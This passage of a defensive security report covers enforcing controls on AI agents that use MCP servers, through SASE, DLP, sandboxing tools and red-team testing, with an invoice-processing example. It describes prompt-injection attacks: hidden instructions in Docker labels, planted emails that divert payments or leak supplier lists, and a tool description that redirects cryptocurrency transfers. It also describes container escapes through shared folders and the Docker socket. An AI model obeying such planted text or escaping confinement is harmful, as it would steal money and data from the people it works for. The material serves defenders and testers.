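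Docker had already had trouble with labels in February. The Hacker News (2026) reported that instructions hidden in an image's labels could take over the reasoning of Docker's AI assistant, because the gateway couldn't distinguish descriptions from instructions. In the later case, the label misled ordinary code rather than a model, and a filter for planted instructions would not have flagged a list of folders.

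An earlier flaw let a malicious website or advertisement manipulate the tools behind Docker's gateway. CIRCL's *GHSA-46gc-mwh4-cc5r* (2025) records that it affected only gateways listening on a network port and that version 0.28.0 fixed it. A gateway on an employee's laptop should not listen on a port unless it has to.

Someone who takes over a gateway can use every credential it holds, skip its rules and alter its log. The company should send the log to a separate system as it is written, and limit the gateway's finance credential to creating payments. The accounting system should keep enforcing the account-number rule even if the gateway applies it too, so that the rule still holds if the gateway stops enforcing it.

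## What SASE contributes and lacks for agent traffic

If an employee adds an unapproved MCP server to the host application's settings, the calls go straight to that server and the company's MCP gateway has no record of them. To find such connections, the company has to check all the traffic leaving its machines. Many companies already pay for secure access service edge (SASE), a cloud-based networking and security service that checks traffic to websites and cloud software. Companies that use SASE route their traffic through the provider.

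### From office firewalls to a cloud service

SASE partly addressed a routing problem. Chandramouli (2022) explains in the NIST publication *Guide to a Secure Enterprise Network Landscape* that employees working from home usually connected to the office through an encrypted link. When they opened a cloud application, their traffic went to the office for checking and then back out to the internet. This detour slowed the connection and could overload the office's equipment.

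The analyst firm Gartner coined the term SASE in 2019. According to the summary in Netskope's *Gartner SASE* (2019), Gartner argued that companies now had more users, devices, applications and data outside their own buildings than inside. A SASE provider therefore runs data centres in many regions. Software on each laptop sends the laptop's traffic to one of them, where the provider applies the company's rules before passing it on. Chandramouli points out that the individual services were not new, and that SASE providers sell them as one package. Some suppliers also sell the security services without the networking, as security service edge (SSE).

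The package usually has six parts:

| Part | How it handles a request | In the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-area networking (SD-WAN) | Picks a route based on the type of traffic and the load on each line | Sends payment calls over the faster of two lines |
| Cloud firewall | Allows or blocks a connection by its address and, in newer products, by application | Blocks connections to known attackers' addresses |
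| Secure web gateway | Checks outgoing web requests against rules about sites and content | Blocks an unapproved MCP server |
| Cloud access security broker (CASB) | Finds the cloud services that employees use and applies company rules to them | Finds an unknown AI application with access to an employee's mailbox |
| Data loss prevention (DLP) | Searches content for sensitive data | Stops a file of bank details on its way to a chatbot |
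| Zero-trust network access (ZTNA) | Checks the user and device, then opens a connection to one internal application | Connects accounts staff to the accounting system but not to personnel records |

A CASB can check traffic as it passes, or it can connect to a cloud service's interface and read its settings and records. Cloudflare's *Best Practices for Securing Generative AI with SASE* (2025) describes using the second method with company accounts for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The CASB reports risky settings, such as code execution, and uploaded files that contain sensitive data. This works even if a laptop has no SASE software, but the CASB finds a leaked file only after someone has uploaded it.

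ZTNA applies the zero-trust model to connections, so it has the same difficulty with the planted payment.

### TLS inspection

Almost all of this traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. Without decrypting it, a SASE provider can usually tell which site a request is going to and how much data it contains. That is enough to block a site, but not to find an account number or read the name of a tool. Most checks on content therefore depend on TLS inspection:

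1. The company installs a certificate from the provider on every laptop, so that the laptops trust any other certificate the provider signs.
2. A program on a laptop opens a connection to the mail server. The provider's web gateway intercepts it and presents a certificate of its own in the mail server's name.
3. The program accepts the certificate and sends its request, which the web gateway decrypts and checks.
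4. If the rules allow the request, the web gateway forwards it to the real mail server over a second encrypted connection. It checks the reply in the same way.

In a warning quoted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA Warns of TLS Inspection* (2019), the NSA described the main risk of this technique as abuse of the authority that signs the certificates. An attacker who controlled that authority could impersonate the finance server to every laptop in the company. The web gateway also decrypts the agent's access tokens, so the company should make sure they stay out of the provider's logs.

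TLS inspection also doesn't work with many applications, according to SC Media. Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only one particular certificate for a site and reject the web gateway's replacement. Administrators usually exempt the program or the site from inspection, but if the program is an agent's host application, the exemption removes every content check that SASE could apply to the agent.

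A company may have SASE but inspect little of its traffic. Cato Networks, a SASE supplier, found that 45% of its 2,500 customers inspected TLS traffic and only 3% inspected all the relevant sessions, according to GIXtools' *Cato Networks adds TLS inspection capabilities to SASE platform*. Cato published the figures while promoting an inspection product, but they are a good reason for a company to check what its SASE service decrypts before relying on the service's content rules.

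In its June 2026 SASE guide for federal agencies, the US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer recommends TLS inspection in every case. The guide suggests that machine learning could look for suspicious patterns in traffic that stays encrypted. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guide Helps Agencies Adopt SASE For Zero Trust* describes the guide as vendor-agnostic.

Netskope's *CISA’s SASE Guidance Changes the TIC Compliance Calculus* (2026) argues that an agency that doesn't inspect encrypted traffic would learn that 200 MB had gone to a Microsoft address, but not that an employee had uploaded government data to a personal storage account. It also cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which an AI agent took thousands of actions through encrypted connections. The attack illustrates how much activity encryption can hide, but Netskope gives no evidence that inspection would have stopped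 it.

Netskope has a commercial interest in selling inspection, but it is right that rules that depend on content require it. Patterns in encrypted traffic might reveal an unusually large upload, but not a wrong account number in a payment. An organization doesn't need TLS inspection for calls that go through its own MCP gateway, because the client connects to that gateway deliberately and the gateway can decrypt the request without impersonating another server. Inspection by the SASE provider is most useful for traffic that bypasses the MCP gateway.

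### What SASE can inspect on four routes

SASE works best when an employee types into a chatbot. The browser's request passes through the web gateway, which decrypts it and recognises the application. A Cloudflare feature records prompts and replies, searches them for sensitive data and sorts the prompts into topics such as source code, credentials and financial information. An administrator can combine a topic with a department, for example to let personnel staff ask for employees' personal details during a pay review while blocking everyone else. The feature covers only the chatbots that Cloudflare supports.

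When an agent on the same laptop calls a remote MCP server, it also sends an HTTPS request. After decryption, the provider can read the destination, the access token, the tool name and the arguments. But it first has to recognise the request as MCP, which is harder than recognising a well-known chatbot because an MCP server can have any address.

*How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it* (Gerstenhaber and Johnson) describes two ways Cloudflare has tried to identify MCP traffic. Cloudflare first searched its logs for addresses that contained "mcp" or ended in common paths such as `/sse`. This missed servers with ordinary addresses and occasionally matched unrelated services. Since August 2026, Cloudflare has also looked for the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header. The current revision of the protocol requires this header on every POST request, but older clients can omit it from their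 first request, and the oldest versions did not define it. Checking for the header therefore produces almost no false matches but can miss some MCP traffic.

If the agent calls a local server over standard input and output, the SASE provider receives nothing, though it may be able to inspect the data later. After the file server returns the supplier list, the host application sends it to the model with the rest of the conversation. If the model runs at an outside company, that request leaves the laptop and a DLP rule can search it. The file server's own internet connections do reach the provider, but they carry no tool name and look like any other traffic from the laptop.

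Traffic between two cloud services can bypass SASE. If the company moves the invoice agent to an AI provider's platform, the agent's calls to the finance server travel between two outside data centres and never cross the company's laptops, offices or SASE service. A CASB could find a payment in the services' records if the services share them, but only after the money had gone. The company would do better to configure the platform to send its tool calls through the company's MCP gateway, and to have the finance server refuse calls from anywhere else.

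A similar gap exists inside a company's own cloud. Chandramouli reported in 2022 that over 75% of network traffic already stayed within the local network or ran from server to server, and that security teams could see little of it. Netskope's *Your Zero Trust Policy Has an AI Agent Problem* (2026) adds that a company's internal applications often call models without passing through any cloud inspection point. For this traffic, Netskope sells a separate gateway that runs inside the private network, which implies that its ordinary service doesn't reach it.

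### Finding and blocking MCP servers

For MCP, the clearest benefit of SASE is a list of the remote servers that employees use. Gerstenhaber and Johnson distinguish two problems that this list can reveal. One is "shadow MCP", a connection to a server that nobody at the company has approved. The other is an employee's direct connection to an approved server, which bypasses the company's gateway and therefore its shortened tool list and its log.

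Cloudflare calls its own MCP gateway a portal, and its customers can block both kinds of connection with one rule:

```
experimental.is_mcp == true and
not traffic.onramp in ("mcp_portal")
```

The first line matches requests that Cloudflare has recognised as MCP, and the second excludes those that came through the portal. Before blocking anything, an administrator can run the same test on the logs for a few weeks and approve the servers that employees need.

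The rule misses any MCP traffic that Cloudflare doesn't recognise or decrypt, and it can't stop an employee who connects from a computer without the SASE software. For approved servers, Gerstenhaber and Johnson recommend making the server refuse direct connections. This doesn't help with unapproved servers, because they belong to outsiders who have no reason to refuse such connections.

A list of permitted destinations is stricter because it works whether or not a request looks like MCP. The invoice agent needs only the MCP gateway and the model's provider, so the web gateway could block its access to everything else. If planted text then caused a program to upload the supplier list to a new website, the connection would fail. But the agent shares a laptop with a person who needs the rest of the web. To restrict only the agent, the company has to run it on a separate machine or otherwise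 give its traffic an identity that the SASE service can recognise.

SASE can also control which model receives which data. A company might allow bank details to go to the model provider it has a contract with, but to no other AI service. If employees also have personal accounts with that provider, the web gateway has to decrypt the request to tell the accounts apart. For models that a company runs itself, Cloudflare gives the example of letting only certain data scientists use a model trained on customer data.

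These rules apply equally in every office and to employees at home. A hook inside the host application has access to more information about each call, but a security team would have to configure one for every host application that employees use, and would miss any it didn't know about. For a company with 20 offices and a dozen host applications, a single web gateway rule is much less work.

### DLP and reworded data

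Traditional DLP looks for data with a recognisable form. A European bank account number has a fixed structure and two check digits, so a pattern can find it with few false alarms. DLP can also search for keywords or compare a message with text from known confidential documents.

A model can change the form of data without changing its meaning. The planted email might ask for the account numbers to be spelled out in words or split between two messages. It might instead ask for a summary of which suppliers give the largest discounts and how quickly the company pays them. No pattern would match that summary, even though it would be valuable to a competitor. Cisco's *Securing the Agentic Frontier* (2026) says that traditional tools often miss subtle data leaks through prompts. Cisco has a newer product to sell and gives no figures, but the weakness is real because patterns match the form of data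 and not its meaning.

Sorting messages by topic is reasonable because it can identify a summary of the supplier list as financial information. But nearly everything the invoice agent writes is also financial information, so blocking the topic would stop the agent from working, and exempting the agent would let the leak through.

Exact patterns have the same problem in this example. Every call to `create_payment` contains an account number, so a DLP rule against sending account numbers has to exempt the finance server, and the planted payment passes under that exemption. A rule that Brandt may receive Brandt's own bank details but not another supplier's also can't be enforced by DLP from the number alone, though it can be with information-flow labels.

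DLP is still well suited to catching accidental leaks, because the data isn't disguised when an employee pastes a customer file into a free chatbot or an agent attaches the wrong document. Access keys also have recognisable formats, and legitimate messages to outside parties rarely need to contain them.

A SASE service can also search replies for planted instructions. It has the same difficulty with legitimate invoices as a filter on an MCP gateway, and it has less information than that filter unless the supplier has added support for interpreting MCP results.

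### Rules written for people

Most SASE rules refer to a user, a group and a device. An agent that uses an employee's login on that employee's laptop matches all three. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing the Era of Agentic AI with Prisma SASE* (2026) says that traditional SASE products cannot distinguish a person from an agent.

Some responses are also designed for human readers. A web gateway can redirect an employee from an unapproved AI service to a page that explains the company's policy. An MCP client needs a protocol message, so a call that returned this web page would probably fail with an obscure error. The model might then try another tool. For agents, the company should return a plain refusal instead.

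Tools that look for unusual behaviour may need adjusting too. Hundreds of requests an hour at night would be alarming from an accounts clerk but normal for an agent with a backlog of invoices. If the two share a login, the software either raises constant alerts or learns to ignore behaviour that would have revealed a stolen password.

Even when the agent has its own identity, SASE has little information about the task behind a call. The provider may be able to read the planted email in one request and the payment in another, since both leave the laptop. To use that information, it would have to connect the two requests, work out which invoice the employee meant and look up the purchase order.

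Gartner reached a similar judgement about the products as a whole. Its *Make Three Strategic Moves to Maintain Future SASE Effectiveness* (2025) predicted in July that AI would be one of four forces to substantially change SASE's core requirements. In a December report, which Versa (2026) quotes, Gartner described agents as a large new class of users that traditional platforms "were not built to secure". Gartner invented the category, so it had little reason to criticize it. Suppliers tend to agree, perhaps because they sell extensions. In Fierce Network's *Zero trust for AI agents*, a Versa executive said that many of the possible connections between users, agents, models and MCP servers are "pretty much unsecured today".

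### What the suppliers have added

Five suppliers announced extensions for agents between March and August 2026. The descriptions here are their own claims:

| Supplier | What the supplier says the product does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Gives agents identities, limits their access to applications and watches for unusual behaviour | The description doesn't explain how it reads individual MCP calls |
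| Netskope | Decodes MCP traffic to list servers, tools and prompts, applies DLP and rates the risk of each server | Calls from private networks to models need a second product |
| Cloudflare | Detects direct MCP connections and separates them from portal traffic | Detection needs TLS inspection and misses local servers |
| Palo Alto Networks | Tells people from agents in its own browser and blocks prompt injection there | An agent outside that browser doesn't get the browser's checks |
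| Versa | Checks each action against the user's role and company policy, and asks a person when necessary | Covers only Versa's own assistant for network operations |

These products differ more than their marketing suggests. Versa's comes closest to checking individual actions, but it would not help with the invoice agent. Netskope and Cloudflare handle ordinary MCP traffic. Since March, Cloudflare (2026) has let customers send portal traffic through its web gateway, where DLP rules can block sensitive data on its way to an MCP server. As of August, however, portals could not yet reach servers on private networks, and Cloudflare had yet to release rules for specific tools in the traffic it detects. Palo Alto Networks also wrote in August that its access service "will" gain a gateway for traffic to models, MCP servers and other agents.

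None of the five announcements gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate or outside test results, so "blocks prompt injection" could mean that a product stops nearly every attack or only the obvious ones. Palo Alto Networks also says its browser assesses the "true intent" of people and agents, but doesn't explain how. Doing this reliably would be a remarkable achievement, so a buyer should ask for evidence before removing any other check. The discovery features are easier to believe, because reading a header or a list of addresses is simple and a company can confirm the result on its own network in an afternoon.

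### Zero Trust Agentic Access

*Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (Wang, Raskar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a successor to ZTNA called Zero Trust Agentic Access. ZTNA checks whether a user may connect to an application. Under the proposal, an agent would also check the agent at the other end before dealing with it.

Each agent would have a signed record of its identity, owner and capabilities. Outside organisations could add certificates and reputation scores. Before accepting a request from a supplier's agent, the invoice agent would look up the supplier's agent's record in a shared registry and verify the signatures. The company could refuse agents that come from certain countries or lack a particular certificate. Wang and colleagues treat newly registered agents as a special risk because nobody has had time to judge them, but leave the remedy to later work.

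The idea addresses a real gap, because a SASE service may have only an unfamiliar agent's address to judge it by. It would make Brandt's agent harder to impersonate, but it wouldn't help much if the real agent passed on a planted instruction, because the agent's signature and reputation would still be good. The paper describes an architecture and reports no tests. The registry would be useful only once many organisations had joined.

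### Dividing the rules in the invoice company

SASE should enforce rules that depend on who is connecting, where the traffic is going, or whether it contains data in a recognisable format. Software that holds the company's own records or the earlier steps in the task should enforce rules that depend on that information.

| Rule | Where to put it |
|---|---|
| No unapproved MCP servers or chatbots | SASE |
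| Bank details go only to the contracted model provider, among AI services | SASE |
| No access keys in outgoing messages | SASE, with a second check in the mail service |
| No direct connections to the finance server | The finance server, with SASE to find attempts |
| The account number must match the supplier's record | The accounting system |
| No supplier list to outside recipients | The host application, with the recipient rule in the mail service |
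| The file server opens only certain folders and makes no internet connections | The employee's laptop |

Cloudflare divides the work similarly for its own staff. Gerstenhaber and Johnson describe a check called WriteGuard that runs inside the company's internal MCP servers. Each tool has a risk level, and WriteGuard allows reads, adds a record to permitted writes and blocks critical actions before they run. Employees can't avoid it by switching host applications. Cloudflare sells network inspection and could easily have put this check in the network, but it chose the server, where the software has already identified the caller and interpreted the arguments.

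If the invoice company already has SASE, it should first turn on discovery of MCP servers, since this takes little work and may reveal connections nobody has reviewed. If it doesn't, one invoice agent is a poor reason to buy it, because the accounting system can already stop the planted payment and the mail service can stop the message to a stranger. Even with SASE, the file server would need limits on the laptop itself.

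## Confining local servers and outgoing connections

The invoice agent's file server runs with the employee's permissions, but it should open only certain folders and make no internet connections. Software on the employee's laptop has to enforce those limits, because no gateway handles the server's messages and no access token restricts it.

MCP itself does little to confine local servers. The Model Context Protocol security policy does not classify attacks between a client and its local server as vulnerabilities, since the two may run with the same rights. An older feature, roots, let a client tell a server which folders to work in, but it is now deprecated. The Agentic AI Foundation lists tool arguments, resource addresses and the server's own configuration as replacements. Roots and its replacements all depend on the server to respect the limit, so they cannot stop a malicious server.

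A local server can be dangerous before it sends its first message, because the host application starts it by running a command from its settings. In one example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, that command installs a package and then uploads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines. A client with one-click installation must show the full command and ask for approval, but few accounts employees could judge whether the command is safe. The documentation also recommends running local servers in a sandbox with minimal rights, which is much more useful advice.

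### Routes that bypass MCP

If the company gives the invoice agent a command line to convert scanned invoices, the agent could also use it to upload the supplier list to a website, or to call the accounting system with a password it found on the disk. Neither action is an MCP request, so the gateway would not receive it.

To enforce its MCP rules, the company has to close these other routes. It should remove accounting credentials from every place the agent can read, and limit which files and connections the agent's commands can use. It also has to prevent the agent from editing the host application's settings. Otherwise, the agent could add a "server" whose start-up command runs outside these limits, and might also avoid the approval dialog.

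A server without a command-line tool needs limits too. The NSA warns that flaws that let someone run arbitrary code can easily arise in MCP environments.

### Limits on files, system calls and connections

| Means | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Access to the employee's private files and the host application's settings | Internet connections; files that every account can read |
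| File-system limits | Access to anything outside the listed folders | Misuse of the files in those folders |
| System-call filter | Whole types of action, such as opening a network connection | Misuse of the types it permits |
| Container | Access to the laptop's other files and programs | Shared folders; flaws in the operating system's kernel |
| Outgoing proxy with a list of permitted destinations | Connections to all other destinations | Data sent to a permitted destination |

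A separate account is the simplest of these. An administrator creates an account for the file server and lets it read two folders. This works on any common operating system, but the administrator also needs to restrict the server's network access.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the next two mechanisms for agents that run commands on Linux. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, restricts a program and everything it starts to listed folders, and needs no administrator rights. It can also restrict TCP connections by port number, but this is a weak control on its own because almost every website uses port 443.

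A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for example to open a file. A filter can safely forbid a whole type of call, but checking a file name or network address is harder. The program passes only the memory location of the name or address, so another part of the program can change the name or address after the filter checks it and before the kernel reads it. Sandlock therefore leaves file rules to Landlock. For connections that need a closer check, Sandlock copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself.

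Sandlock started a program in about 6 milliseconds on the researchers' workstation, compared with about 300 for a Docker container. The difference matters for a coding agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute, but hardly at all for a file server that starts once a day. Sandlock can also tighten the limits during a task. For example, it can allow internet access while a package installs, then cut the connection when the tests start, since they may not need it.

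Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different rights. The invoice company could convert attachments in a stage that has no network access and no supplier list. If a malicious attachment took over the converter, it could access only the invoice it came with. Sandlock needs a recent Linux kernel, and its protection depends on that kernel having no exploitable flaws.

A container's settings can undo the protection it provides. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes two ways a compromised server can escape its container. It can write a malicious script to a shared folder and have it run on the host. If it can use the Docker socket, through which programs send commands to Docker, it can also start a new container with access to the host's whole disk. The company should share folders as read-only where possible and never share the socket.

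### Lists of permitted destinations

An outgoing proxy works only if the server has no other route to the internet. The company first blocks all of the server's direct connections, then has the proxy forward requests only to the destinations on its list.

A simpler method is to look up each permitted name when the server starts and allow only the resulting IP addresses. This prevents an attacker from later pointing a permitted name at another machine. But large hosting companies serve many customers from one address, so the rule may also let the attacker's site through. Wang and Zheng therefore want rules based on the host name, request type and path. For encrypted traffic, such rules depend on TLS inspection.

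Even a precise list of allowed services can't prevent every leak, because many of those services accept data from anyone. If a server is allowed to connect to a cloud storage provider, malicious code can upload the supplier list to the attacker's account there. DLP would probably miss a reworded copy.

The file server needs no destinations at all, so the company can simply disable its network access.

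### How AgentBound limits MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) applies limits like these to MCP servers without changing their code. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that describes its purpose and lists the capabilities it needs, much like the permissions of an Android app. These capabilities can include access to files, environment variables, other programs, networks, and devices such as cameras. AgentBound blocks anything the manifest doesn't list.

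In AgentBound, a server's manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files. The user approves specific folders, environment variables or web addresses when the server starts, although a developer can also put permanent ones in the manifest. AgentBound then runs the server in a Docker container that holds only those folders and variables, with a firewall that permits only those addresses.

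A manifest for the invoice company's file server could look like this. The capability name is AgentBound's, and the other field names are illustrative:

```
{
  "description": "Reads purchase orders and supplier records",
  "capabilities": ["mcp.ac.filesystem.read"],
  "runtime_permissions": [
    {"path": "/home/employee/orders", "access": "read-only"},
    {"path": "/home/employee/suppliers", "access": "read-only"}
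  ]
}
```

| Attempt by the file server | Result |
|---|---|
| Open a purchase order | Allowed |
| Open a file of saved passwords | Refused, because the container doesn't hold that folder |
| Change an account number in the supplier list | Refused, because the folder is read-only |
| Upload the supplier list to a website | Refused, because the manifest lists no network capability |
| Request network access at start-up | AgentBound stops the server |
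| Return the whole supplier list to the agent | Allowed |

The planted email gets through in the last row, so the company still needs the recipient rule and the limit of one supplier record per request.

### Generating the manifests

Few existing servers have manifests, so Bühler and colleagues had language models write them. One model read a server's code and documentation and produced five drafts, which a stronger model merged. They did this for 296 of the most popular MCP servers, once with each of two permission vocabularies, at a total cost of $99.25. About 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files.

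The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. Because 74% of the developers never responded, the reported accuracy of 80.9% is based on few replies. The paper's percentages work out to 17 manifests accepted, four rejected and four still under discussion, and 17 of the 21 decided manifests is about 81%. One developer objected that the manifest granted permission to read local files, which the server never did.

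Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with these on 787 of 816 individual capabilities (96.4%), but easy entries inflate that figure. Most servers obviously don't need a camera or Bluetooth, and each such entry counts as agreement. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would break a server's functions without weakening security. A person should still review every manifest before using it.

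### Attacks blocked and missed

In the first test, a malicious server tried to steal an SSH key. It succeeded without AgentBound. With only its network access blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With its file access also limited, it couldn't open the key.

The researchers then tried 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. AgentBound stopped eight, failed to stop five, and partly stopped one that combined several attacks. It stopped a maps server that secretly replaced Google's address with an attacker's. It also blocked attacks that depended on reading forbidden files or running shell commands.

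The attacks that confinement failed to stop all stayed within the permissions granted or did not involve the computer's resources. In one, a clock server's tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server, but the clock server itself did nothing forbidden. Another inserted commands into a query to a database that a server was allowed to use. Under confinement, these attacks look the same as normal work, so the company needs rules on the calls themselves.

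The test also relied on good manifests, which were written by hand or generated from harmless versions of the servers. A model that generates a manifest from malicious code might list exactly the rights the attack needs, so the reviewer should consider the server's purpose as well as what its code does.

AgentBound slows servers too little for speed to be a reason to leave them unconfined. It added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's start-up time, depending on the server and computer. After that, common operations took an average of 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux.

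During start-up, AgentBound installs the server's package inside the container before it restricts the network, so a malicious installation script might send out files from the shared folders. The company can avoid this by preparing the container in advance and starting it with no network access. AgentBound also relies on Docker and the Linux kernel, so a flaw in either could let a server escape the container.

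### Signed servers that leak data

Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* why a publisher's signature is not enough reason to trust a server, although many companies rely on it. A signature proves who published a particular version and that nobody has altered it since, but that version may already have contained hidden code when it was signed, whether the publisher put it there or it came from a compromised component.

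In the main example, a signed server sends documents to an outside service that extracts the text. One call gives the server a confidential salary sheet. Hidden code in the server keeps a copy and adds it to a later request that should contain only an invoice. The service receives the salaries even though the signature is valid and the destination is permitted.

The researchers tested a similar server against MCPGuard-Dynamic, a tool from Meta that limits the files and destinations available to MCP servers. Its kernel-level controls blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted host, but the hidden copy got through in all three trials under each of the tool's seven configurations. This is not a fault in MCPGuard-Dynamic, which controls where data can go but does not guarantee which data is sent there.

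Their own prototype, Germline, controls what each running copy of the server can read:

1. At installation, Germline loads the server's code into a clean process that never receives user data.
2. For each call, it uses the company's data labels to work out which items each destination may receive.
3. It copies the clean process, usually once, but more often if the destinations may receive different items. Each copy gets only the items its destination may receive.
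4. A broker handles all outside connections and forwards a request only from the copy assigned to that destination.
5. Germline deletes the copies after the call.

The hidden code still runs, but it can't add the salary sheet to the invoice request because its copy never received the sheet. This holds even when one call includes both documents, because Germline makes a second copy that holds both and prepares the answer for the agent, and the broker never forwards that copy's requests to the text service.

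Aun and colleagues ran 51 attacks three times each. Each of the first four rows below adds one protection to the row above:

| Protection | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 |
| Labels on results | 108 |
| Limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| New process for each call | 15 |
| Germline with one copy for all destinations | 9 |
| Complete Germline | 0 |

In another test of 91 generated attacks, a list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own host, but none of the 20 that used a permitted destination. Germline stopped all 91. The researchers created the attacks themselves, so the leak rates don't show how common such code is. They also prove that Germline prevents these leaks whatever the hidden code does, as long as the kernel, the broker and the labels are correct. The proof doesn't cover leaks through the timing of requests.

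Germline worked with four official MCP servers without changes to their code. In 780 calls, every result matched the unprotected server's, except for the current time. Some other servers would need to be changed to save their data through the broker, because Germline erases anything a server keeps in memory between calls. Germline also can't copy a remote server, so it can only label that server's replies cautiously, which blocks some legitimate work.

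Germline raised the median time for a call to the official servers from between 1 and 18 milliseconds to between 39 and 110. The median time for a complete agent task was 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 for the other set-ups. The larger burden is probably the labelling, since someone has to decide which data each destination may receive. Germline also addresses only leaks, so a harmful command that contains no confidential data can still go to a permitted destination.

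Germline would add little to the file server, which has no network access. A server that sends invoices to an outside text service would benefit more, but the researchers plan to release the code only with a later version of the paper. Until then, the company can start a new process for each call and give it only one document. In the tests, a new process took about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per call, which is an acceptable delay for a server that handles bank details.

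## Testing the enforcement and keeping an audit record

Suppose the invoice company now has a payment rule, a recipient rule, a gateway for its remote servers and a file server with no internet access. Any of these can fail unnoticed. For example, one wrong setting could connect the file server to the internet while the agent went on paying invoices as usual. The company should therefore attack its own deployment before relying on it, and keep records of what the agent does.

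### The test procedure

The tests should run on a copy of the deployment with invented suppliers and no real money.

1. List every route from the agent to the money, the mail and the files, including routes that bypass MCP.
2. Send a forbidden request along each route from a script, without involving the model.
3. Plant instructions wherever an outsider can write, then give the agent its normal work.
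4. Run ordinary tasks with the checks on, and again with them off.
5. Repeat the tests after any change of model, tool or rule.

For the first two steps, the company's list might begin like this:

| Route | Forbidden request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Through the gateway to the finance server | Pay a dummy account that matches no order | The payment rule refuses |
| Straight to the finance server | The same payment, with the agent's own token | The server refuses the connection |
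| Straight to the accounting system | The same payment, with any password on the laptop | The laptop holds no such password |
| Through the mail server | Send a dummy supplier record to a stranger | The mail service holds the message |
| From the file server to the internet | Upload a dummy file | The connection fails |
| From another agent | Ask the invoice agent to pay the dummy account | The payment rule refuses |

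A refused request is weak evidence that a rule works unless a permitted request succeeds by the same route. If the tester has misspelled the tool's name, for example, the server will refuse a payment regardless of its rules. One check can also hide a fault in another. If the gateway refuses the payment, the request never reaches the accounting system, so the tester should switch off the gateway's rule and send the payment again to test the accounting system's own check.

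In the third step, the planted text should appear in email bodies, scanned invoices and tool descriptions, and the attacks should have different aims. *MetaPI* (2026), a method for turning ordinary agent benchmarks into prompt-injection tests, separates attacks that add a new action from attacks that deflect an action the task already requires. For the invoice agent, emailing the supplier list is a new action, while changing the account number in a payment is a deflection. Deflection attacks could be used in fewer tasks but succeeded more often.

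The tester should record both whether the model proposed the forbidden call and whether the call took effect. If the model ignores 199 of 200 planted emails, the rules have been tested only once. A script that always obeys the planted text can replace the model and test the rules every time, much like the scripted attacks in Liu's June 2026 benchmark.

The tester should check the accounting system or the outside mailbox to see whether a call took effect, because the agent's final answer is poor evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which most scenarios required attackers to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final answer. Participants still carried out 8,648 successful attacks.

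Scripted requests take minutes, so the company can run them after every change. Tests with planted text take longer and matter most when the model changes. If a provider updates models without changing their names, the company should also run the planted-text tests on a schedule.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) recommends that both people and AI systems test controls before deployment. It restricts AI testers to cases where straying from the task could not harm critical systems, so the test copy should have no route to the live accounting system. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but their advice to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations applies equally to companies that only use agents.

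### Four measures and two sums

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Attack success | Trials in which the forbidden action took effect, divided by all attack trials |
| Task success | Ordinary tasks the agent completed correctly, divided by all ordinary tasks |
| Wrongly refused calls | Legitimate calls the checks refused, divided by all legitimate calls |
| Added delay | Time with the checks minus time without them, as a median and a 95th percentile |

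The company needs all four, because a deployment that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. One gateway in GatewayBench scored well on resisting attacks partly because its agent rarely completed any task.

An average success rate can also hide how often the attacks that matter most succeed. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested five attacks that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between them. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. An outsider can send 25 emails almost as easily as one, so attack success rates should be reported with the number of attempts allowed.

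Repetition matters for ordinary work too. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, describes pass^k, a measure of whether an agent succeeds repeatedly at the same task. An agent that gets a task right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

Suppose 200 independent attack trials produce no successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

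p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

The trials also have to be independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated. If the company's 200 emails were ten ideas in twenty wordings each, and all the wordings of an idea succeeded or failed together, it would have only ten independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 26%.

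Reading an exact rule, such as the account match, and testing its edge cases gives better evidence than testing it on thousands of emails. The statistics are most useful for the parts that depend on a model's judgement.

If the checks wrongly refuse 0.5% of 10,000 legitimate calls a day, they stop 50 of them. Staff would spend more than four hours a day sorting these out at five minutes each. If the checks also stopped one real attack on one of those days, 50 of that day's 51 refusals would be false alarms, and staff might well stop reading them carefully. A test of 200 legitimate calls could easily miss the problem, because at that rate it has a 37% chance of showing no wrong refusals. Running new rules in a mode that only logs their decisions gives a better estimate of the rate.

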